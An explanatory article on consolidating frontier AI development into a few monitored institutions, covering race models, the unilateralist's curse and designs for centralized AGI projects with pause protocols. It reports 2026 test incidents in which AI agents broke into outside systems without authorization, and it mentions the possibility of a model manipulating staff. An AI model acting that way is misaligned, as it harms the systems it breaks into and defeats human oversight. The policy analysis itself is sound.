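# Consolidating AI research into large, closely monitored institutions to slow unsafe development

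## The proposal and what would have to be true for it to work

In debates about AI safety, consolidation means moving development of the most capable AI systems into fewer, larger institutions through mergers, public projects or legal restrictions. Supporters fear that developers are making AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning to make it safe. They hope that a few closely monitored institutions would work more slowly and carefully than many competing ones. Critics doubt that these institutions could include every important developer, and some fear that the institutions themselves would be dangerous.

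In March 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, wrote that the world would do well to gather AI researchers into "larger, better monitored, more bureaucratic systems" that took their time and worked under mandatory oversight. The comment appeared under a post by Raymond Arnold (2023), *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, about how difficult a single company would find it to build powerful AI in cautious steps and to stop when the next step looked too dangerous. The commenter saw no way to achieve this consolidation, because independent researchers and small groups would not all volunteer to work safely enough. Those left outside might matter, because one of them could make the final breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though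 the commenter guessed that a big laboratory was four to five times as likely to do so as a small group or individual.

The commenter's odds of four or five to one give the big laboratories a chance of about 80% to 83% of making the breakthrough, assuming somebody makes it. On that estimate, if a government brought every big laboratory under perfect control and changed nothing else, there would still be a chance of about 17% to 20% that the breakthrough happened elsewhere. The estimate is only a considered guess, because the commenter offered no data on who trains the leading models or who invents the methods behind them.

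The commenter also worried that the inventor would announce the advance to everyone before anybody could decide to keep it quiet, and that reckless people elsewhere would then act on it. How much damage an announcement could do depends on the two main ingredients of AI development. These are compute, the computing power developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a more capable system out of the same compute. Small groups are short of compute. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a proposal for organising safety research, independent researchers mostly work with models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. So a small group's breakthrough would more likely be a method than a finished system.

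A lone inventor's method could still spread to companies with far more compute. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of those years scaling up. Now that they have scaled up, any leading company that believed in a new method could quickly give it enormous compute. *AGI in a vulnerable world* gives two reasons to expect publication. Machine-learning researchers have strong norms of openness, and an organisation that turns secretive may find it harder to recruit. If so, the lone inventor is dangerous mainly because a large company could read the paper and scale up the method. This slightly strengthens the case for consolidation, since a single institution could decline to scale up a published idea, but that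 would only prevent the danger if the institution held nearly all the compute.

### Who is at the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building them. In December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranks that Anthropic model first of 74 on its general index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks and thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that the same Anthropic and OpenAI models lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Behind the three leaders, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia build their own models in the United States.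 China has dozens of developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that this spread of work across many developers is a difference between the two industries that gets too little attention.

### Size, monitoring, bureaucracy and slowness

The commenter asked for four properties at once. An institution can have any one of them without the others, although people commonly picture a government laboratory as having all four.

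Size does not by itself make an AI developer safe or subject it to outside scrutiny, as the record of the leading companies shows. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists incidents from 2026 involving some of their systems: a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation during tests; and Google's Gemini hacked three companies, also during testing. The public learned of many such cases from the companies' own disclosures, which LawAI's managing director for US law and policy has called insufficient, asking for mandatory incident reporting instead. The list does not show that large developers are more careless than small ones, since few small ones run agents this capable.

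Monitoring does not require a merger. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes a government giving its regulatory staff the power to demand information and wide discretion over how to use it. Officials could supervise ten separate companies this way just as well as one. What the monitors may do with their information matters more. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that people conflate oversight and control, and they reserve "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time. They are writing about AI systems, but the distinction also applies to institutions. An inspector who reads an incident report a month later has oversight of a laboratory, while one who can halt a training run has some control of it. The commenter's "mandatory oversight" could mean either.

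Bureaucracy can be a real safeguard, but extensive rules don't guarantee careful conduct. Someone else replying to Arnold described quality engineers in regulated manufacturing, who check every proposed change against the rules and can veto it. Another respondent's wife had worked with dangerous viruses in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. Staff there trained for about a month and had to pass an exam before they could enter. By this account, they then put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits signalled the need, and worked through the night to finish experiments. This is a second-hand memory of one laboratory, so it doesn't show how common such lapses are.

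Slowing research is also separable from consolidating it. One of Arnold's respondents, who had spent years in chip and self-driving-car design, described teams that work to intense schedules but are extremely careful, because a missed bug can sink the company. The group that looks for faults is often larger than the one that designs the product. The wartime atomic bomb project was huge, secret and closely guarded, and its managers built it for speed. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* distinguishes centralised infrastructure, as at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, from a centralised goal, such as building a bomb or sequencing the human genome. Pooling staff and machines does little to determine the pace of research if the people in charge have orders to get somewhere first. Developers can also slow down without pooling. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the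 AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the preceding weeks to a motor race under a caution flag, although no developer had signed a formal agreement to slow down. By November the leading companies were again releasing stronger models.

People who favour consolidation differ about which of these properties they want most. A clumsy rule can satisfy those who want delay for its own sake, because it still takes time to obey, but not those who want care. Arnold was drawn to both positions. He wanted AI to develop more slowly across the board, so he did not find blanket restrictions obviously crazy, but he expected pointless red tape to provoke a backlash.

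### Degrees of consolidation

Proposals range from arrangements that leave every company standing to a world with one developer. In rising order:

- Outside evaluators in existing firms: the companies stay separate, and embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to staff, systems and records, watch them from within.
- Licensing: a government forbids frontier work, or the release of its results, without official approval.
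- Merger or consortium: rival developers pool their researchers and compute in one organisation, or in a joint body that they all own.
- National project: a state builds or takes over a single project, a body that does all the frontier development in the country.
- International monopoly: governments agree on one project for the whole world and prohibit the rest.

Strictly speaking, the first of these is monitoring without consolidation, but it belongs on the scale because governments may well choose between it and a more interventionist option. A policy-minded reader of Arnold's post drew that contrast. The reader suggested that if the US government came to see AI as a critical security asset, it might create a new "Manhattan Project" under the Defense Department, or it might leave the laboratories in place and send defence and intelligence officials to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as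 resident inspectors with a good deal of decision-making power.

Political debate in 2026 has centred on lighter measures. Siegler describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models from across the industry. Neither would directly reduce the number of developers. Licensing could, if small developers could not afford to qualify, and much would then depend on what was licensed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out objections to the two usual options, regulating uses and regulating models. Rules about uses still burden developers by deterring customers, and can be more onerous than rules about models. Rules about models regulate the wrong thing, since a powerful system now often combines several models with other software and hardware. Licensing the developing organisation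 avoids some of these problems and is the closest option to consolidation, because the regulator would decide who may do the work at all.

### The conditions

The argument for any of the heavier arrangements works only if four things are true. The new institution must be safer than the developers it replaces. It must cover the actors who matter. Developers it does not cover, from individuals to foreign laboratories, must not overtake it. And it must create less danger than it removes.

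The main reason to expect a consolidated institution to be safer is that it would have fewer rivals. Developers in a race are tempted to spend less on safety to avoid falling behind, and merging removes that temptation between the merged parties. Having fewer independent decision-makers also reduces exposure to the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so the step is taken too often. Neither point guarantees good conduct inside the institution, and Arnold thought large organisations find it especially hard to stop a project that has momentum. One respondent replied that outside force, and probably only outside force, produces a serious safety culture, and predicted that a regulator would turn out to be behind nearly every company's highly developed risk management. Arnold doubted that even the best regulations he could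 imagine would be sufficient for safe AGI development once real bureaucracies had implemented them.

Consolidation would cover the leading developers more easily in the United States than in China. A merger of three American companies would take in the present leaders, but a Chinese merger would first have to identify which developers to include. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month, the model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul considers this variety a national strength because one or two failures would not remove China from the frontier. The same variety would make global consolidation harder, since many developers could be left out and it would be hard to predict which ones.

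Outsiders also have inexpensive ways to catch up. Some start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Others use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both methods shorten the catch-up lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to smaller or poorer developers. An institution that deliberately slows its research gives outsiders more time to catch up.

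The commenter's odds can be used to estimate how much slowing the big laboratories would raise the chance that outsiders come first. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady rate, and that the big laboratories' rate is four times the outsiders'. Outsiders then come first 20% of the time. If consolidation halves the big laboratories' rate and doesn't change the outsiders', the odds fall to two to one, and outsiders come first 33% of the time. If the odds start at five to one, the outsiders' share rises from 17% to 29%.

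Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much more dangerous the outsiders are. If their breakthroughs are no more likely to end in disaster than those of today's big laboratories, the shift towards outsiders adds no risk, and any safety improvement inside the institution reduces it. Now suppose a breakthrough leads to disaster with probability d at today's big laboratories, 2d among outsiders and d′ at the new institution. The overall risk per breakthrough is 0.8 × d + 0.2 × 2d, or 1.2d, before consolidation and ⅔ × d′ + ⅓ × 2d afterwards. The second figure is lower only if d′ is less than 0.8d, so the institution would have to be more than a fifth safer than today's big laboratories to reduce the risk. However, the average wait for a breakthrough from any source would be two-thirds longer, and the calculation leaves out what safety researchers might do with that time. The assumptions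 are crude, since outsiders probably wouldn't keep working at the same pace, but the example shows that slowness and coverage have to be judged together, because who is left out matters more as the institution slows down.

The institution itself could also be a danger. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that some AI risks favour restricting access while the risk of concentrated power favours spreading it, and expects neither extreme to turn out well. On this view, a future controlled by a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone in it were comfortable. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, cites the history of the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose at critical moments to keep its foundations free for anyone to build on, and which then produced more innovation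 than any single company could have planned. The comparison has some force as an estimate of what a monopoly might forgo, but it is a weaker answer to people who fear one catastrophic accident, because a badly designed website did not endanger everyone else.

This last condition matters more as consolidation increases. Resident inspectors add a check on existing companies without removing any competitors. An international monopoly would leave no competitor to expose its mistakes and no other laboratory for a dissenting researcher to join. Arnold counted researchers' ability to leave among the obstacles to a pause, since staff who disagree with stopping can continue their work elsewhere. But leaving is also one of the few ways researchers can refuse to go along with an institution that has gone wrong.

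## Formal models of competing developers and lone actors

Consolidation might lower risk by reducing rivalry between developers and by leaving fewer actors who can take a dangerous step alone. Researchers have built simple models of both effects. Working through them by hand shows that part of the case for merging developers depends on the models' assumptions.

### The race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the first AI determines the outcome.

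A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team gains at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, so skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, and recklessness matters more when µ is small.

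Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own precautions while the others keep theirs. The easiest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

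1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. In this formula, doubling the number of teams does exactly as much harm as doubling their enmity.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/K, capped at 1, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. More capable teams therefore take more care, and the most capable team still wins. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and (K/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) when µ is above K.

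When all teams have full information, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would gain nothing by doing so, which is Δ/e, again up to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no greater than e. For larger µ, it is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

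With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities raises it too. The safest condition is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

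Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Otherwise, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce their number was to encourage groups to merge.

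That advice depends heavily on how they set up the race. In their model, a lone team has no rival to beat and loses nothing by choosing complete safety (s = 1), so a monopoly carries no risk. They assumed that any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score, and that only a rival gives a team a reason to hurry. A real monopolist might not know how to make its system safe at any speed, and investors or a president might press it to hurry. The advice also depends on the winner-takes-all assumption. If the runner-up could still finish and cause a disaster, its precautions would matter too.

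The model shows more convincingly that racing can hurt the racers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later restatement, gives each firm's expected payoff when all capabilities are public as the chance of a safe outcome multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. The firms cannot all improve their odds of winning at once, so when they all cut corners they only reduce the chance of a safe outcome. They would do better under a rule that bound them all, whether or not they merged.

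### What later models change

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with a series of development rounds. In each round, safe developers accept a lower payoff to take precautions, while unsafe ones skip the precautions and move faster. But in the baseline version, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it, so the model poorly describes a catastrophe that would affect everyone. The same limit applies to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a short, stylised race. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. This fits the 2013 model's private-knowledge case, where weaker teams take fewer precautions, but the finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a test planned in advance.

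In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds it. They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. According to the university's own account (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

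Two of their results complicate the case for consolidation. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. A government that merged developers and then sharply limited the remaining firms' compute could therefore lose some of the benefit. Adding a developer, which is close to the opposite of a merger, also sometimes helps. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

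Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the effect of rivalry might be. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan adopts both figures and sets the model's parameters so that three competing laboratories race at exactly that speed. If a single rule held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four or five.

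The reason is in the condition for delay. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if waiting lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage that a month's lead gives in the contest for the market, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is there because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is there because a lead takes customers from rivals. With Gan's numbers the sum is 0.083 for three laboratories. Under a common rule it is only r, or 0.0025.

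With N = 1, the formula also reduces to r, so merging all the laboratories has the same effect as a common rule. A merger would be better only if it were easier to enforce. Weaker measures are much less effective. If one laboratory alone adopts the slow pace, it achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals slow down only partway. If every laboratory raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% but chooses its own speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, and the laboratories offset some of the extra safety by going faster. Inspectors who can check precautions but cannot limit speed would therefore lose some of the benefit to faster development.

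In Gan's model, laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Still, the result is awkward for supporters of a closed single project, because complete openness removes the same temptation to get ahead.

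These percentages are illustrative, since the starting risk is somebody's judgement and Gan chose or fitted the rest. The assumption that safety researchers learn something useful each month matters more than any particular figure, because it is the reason delay reduces risk. If they learned nothing, slower development would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing laboratories nor coordinated ones would gain by waiting. Adding laboratories also has a weaker effect if each brings a fixed amount of danger. Beyond three laboratories, each may then race less hard, although the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

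A monopolist in these later models is less cautious than the lone team in the 2013 model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose advances might permanently end both firms' profits. In its model, a monopolist keeps going until the proportional gain in profit from further development no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. Two competitors who can see each other stop go at least that far, and at most as far as a firm that wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. These two limits are close together in several of the paper's examples, so merging two firms that can watch each other might gain very little. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, though, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

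### Rivals who can watch each other

Models in which teams interact repeatedly disagree most sharply with Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result about the value of watching a rival. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so knowing more about rivals can only intensify the competition. Teams that meet repeatedly can use that knowledge to reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g. A shared disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which a rival's capability reduces it. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − g)α,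 racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, the firms may either keep to a safe pace or race.

If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer the safe pace, but each would race if it expected the other to race. The problem in this case is mistrust. A merger is one way to address it, and inspection is another, because a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal systems for a time before deployment.

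Disclosure can still backfire. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps people defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose, so they keep quiet more often. But if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower chance of an accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk overall. Paying laboratories to report can remove this guarantee, because some will then issue warnings that increase the overall risk. A merged institution could circulate a warning internally without alarming a competitor, although outsiders would still learn from a public one.

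Competition can delay releases as well as hasten them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release systems that may prove unsafe. The advantage of being first can cause premature release, especially when the firms use similar technology, so that if one system is safe, the other probably is too. But each firm can also learn from the other's release, and if private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to go first. Competition for a reputation for safety could also slow some developers down, though none of these models is built around it.

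Merging AI developers within one country does not end competition between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between pausing completely and racing at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a non-mathematical paper by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, leaders who promote a merged national project as a way to win could create the kind of rivalry that the merger was meant to remove.

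### One optimist among many

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the unilateralist's curse arises even without rivalry, among agents who all want what is best for everyone, if each acts on their own judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Similarly, the first developer to release a dangerous model is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger.

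The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a step is in fact harmful and that each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their judgements are independent, the chance that nobody takes the step is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of developing AI unsafely, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one actor, 23% with five and 92% with fifty, even though no individual is less careful in the larger groups.

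N includes only actors able to take the step. A handful of companies can train a frontier model today, but many more will be able to once methods spread and compute gets cheaper, so merging the leaders keeps N small only until others catch up.

The assumption that developers judge independently is also strong. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run similar tests. If fifty actors fall into five camps, and everyone in a camp always reaches the same conclusion, there are only five independent judgements, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead drops from 92% to 23%. If all fifty always think alike, it is 5%. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 92%, or about 49%. The more developers already resemble each other, the less a merger reduces the curse.

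Giving the decision to one person removes the unilateralist's curse and lowers the chance of a harmful step to 5%, but leaves nobody to correct that person's mistakes. If five independent judges with the same 5% error rate vote, and the step needs a majority, at least three must make the same mistake, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage acting alone, which separate developers could follow by putting dangerous steps to a binding vote. A consolidated institution could also reduce errors by voting if its reviewers formed their opinions independently, but if they all followed the director, the vote would be no more reliable than the director's judgement alone.

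Restraint can also block beneficial steps. If each actor has an even chance of recognising that a step is beneficial, a single gatekeeper misses it half the time, while five actors free to act alone miss it only 3% of the time. This is one reason to sympathise with the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which complains that people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. Publishing a safety discovery or exposing a cover-up is also a unilateral act. But when a step might be irreversible and catastrophic, the curse is more worrying than a missed opportunity, because somebody can usually take a good step later.

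### Draws from an urn

Some supporters of consolidation think that race models leave out a further danger. They borrow an image from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which inventing a technology is like drawing a ball from an urn without knowing its colour. Every project that builds an AGI draws from an urn of possible AIs, some of which share human aims and some of which don't. One bad draw could cause a catastrophe, and having fewer projects would mean fewer draws.

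The formula is the same as before, but p now stands for the chance that a project produces a dangerous AI. The curse comes from misjudgement, so careful voting can remove it. But a project can produce a dangerous AI through bad luck even when all the developers judged the evidence as well as anyone could, and a vote beforehand would help only if it reduced the number of projects.

The strength of the urn argument depends on whether one bad AI is enough to cause irreparable harm. If attackers have a large advantage over defenders, it could be, however many good systems exist. If well-behaved systems can detect and contain a bad one, additional projects might make the world safer by supplying more defenders. Counting draws is also harder than the urn image suggests. Five companies using nearly the same method may be making something close to one draw between them, while a single project that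 trains a new generation of AI every few months draws again each time. Safety researchers may also be able to reduce the proportion of bad balls over time, so an institution that waited could gain even if it eventually made just as many draws.

### When only the insiders slow down

Most of the calculations so far treat every developer as part of the arrangement, but a real consolidation would leave some out. The earlier calculation based on the LessWrong commenter's odds assumed that outsiders would keep working at the same pace. Turning the five-to-one odds into yearly rates makes it possible to drop that assumption and to count the risk over a fixed period. All the numbers in this example are invented.

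In a hypothetical example, insiders, the developers whom the institution will absorb, make the breakthrough at a rate of 0.10 a year, and outsiders at 0.02. The combined rate is 0.12, so the average wait is 1/0.12, or 8.3 years, and outsiders come first 17% of the time. If an insider's breakthrough has a 20% chance of disaster and an outsider's has a 50% chance, the total risk is 0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 50%, or 25%.

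Now consolidation halves the insiders' rate to 0.05, which again raises the outsiders' share to 29% and lengthens the average wait to 14.3 years. If the institution is no safer than the laboratories it replaced, the total risk rises to 29%. If it uses the time well and cuts its own risk to 10%, the total falls to 21%. Consolidation leaves the total unchanged when the inside risk is 15%, so it reduces the total only if the institution's own risk is more than a quarter lower than its predecessors'.

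Outsiders may change pace as well. Many depend on frontier results, whether through published methods, open-weight models or distillation, and they may slow down when the supply does. They may also speed up, if researchers and investors who dislike the new institution move to them. With the inside risk at 10%, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Outsiders' yearly rate | Outsiders come first | Average wait | Total risk |
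|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consolidation (inside risk 20%) | 0.02 | 17% | 8.3 years | 25% |
| Only insiders slow by half | 0.02 | 29% | 14.3 years | 21% |
| Outsiders also slow by half | 0.01 | 17% | 16.7 years | 17% |
| Outsiders speed up by half | 0.03 | 38% | 12.5 years | 25% |

In the last row, the institution is twice as safe as the laboratories it replaced, but the outsiders' response cancels the whole benefit. How much outsiders depend on the frontier therefore matters about as much as the institution's own safety.

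These totals count disasters regardless of when the breakthrough comes. Slower development looks better over a fixed period. The chance of a disaster within ten years is 17% before consolidation and 11% afterwards if only insiders slow down and the inside risk is 10%. If the inside risk stays at 20%, consolidation makes the eventual outcome worse, but the ten-year figure still falls to 14% because there is a good chance that nobody will have made the breakthrough by then. Someone who expects safety research to advance quickly, or who cares most about people alive today, could reasonably accept a higher eventual risk in exchange for a lower risk over the next ten years.

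The example also assumes, like the 2013 race model, that the first breakthrough determines the outcome. If the urn argument is right, outsiders who arrive second still draw from the urn, and the institution's early success protects people only if the institution can stop those outsiders or defend against what they build.

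## Designs for a consolidated AI institution

A consolidated institution could stop unsafe development, by outsiders or by itself, only if it were given the power to do so. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to work out what powers it would need and who should hold them. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with a worldwide monopoly on training the most advanced AI systems. Its member states would ban such training everywhere else. According to the London think tank Chatham House, Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, also wanted research to move into a controlled, central setting free of the profit motive.

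People often call a consolidated AI institution a "CERN for AI", but the name covers very different plans. Chatham House uses it for a publicly funded laboratory that would study safety while companies kept the most capable systems. This laboratory would not consolidate frontier AI, and it would depend on the companies for access and information. It might also draw safety researchers away from the places where risks first appear. More ambitious designs would change who controls frontier work.

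### Ownership

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to limit the damage from an AGI project directly controlled by the US government, but takes no view on whether such a project would be wise. The government might not need to buy any AI companies, because the Defense Production Act allows it to compel firms to accept defence contracts and to direct scarce materials. It could use these powers to claim the compute it needs, leaving too little for anyone else to train frontier models. Whether it could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed. Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three: find out how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, keep open the option of abandoning the rush to AGI, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists.

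In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor leads, allies buy in at different tiers and the US government gets first use of the results. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Allies would bring money, energy and, above all, their place in the chip supply chain, but would probably get little formal say in return. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the others, who could withdraw if they objected strongly enough.

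Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project in which countries other than the United States would also have votes. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and tied members' votes to their investments. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

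In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a civilian "CERN for AI" that would grow out of existing companies. He leaves its legal form open and focuses more on how rivals could build trust. One company could commit 1% of its compute, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its commitment to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed, so that nobody takes a large risk alone.

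*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping development in companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Bostrom is neutral between one company and several. In the single-company version, the host government could license only that company, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals. The main attraction is that property law already exists and investors understand it, whereas a new international body would need years of negotiation. Bostrom also argues that a US government project would shut out the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. That is true of formal ownership, but shares would give people influence according to their wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

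### Stopping and monitoring the work

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how a project could stop itself. There are seven safety features:

- Information escalation: technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership quickly, and can dissent without fear of retaliation.
- Pause protocols: staff and leaders can halt training, and work restarts only after a review.
- Board oversight: civilian technical experts approve or refuse the riskiest steps.
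- Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division: analysts track foreign progress and prepare for crises, separately from the teams building AGI, who might gain from exaggerating a rival's lead.
- A verification project: engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
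- An automated research plan: the board limits how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run halted for more than about an hour would require approval from someone more senior, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the protocols to the practice in Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it.

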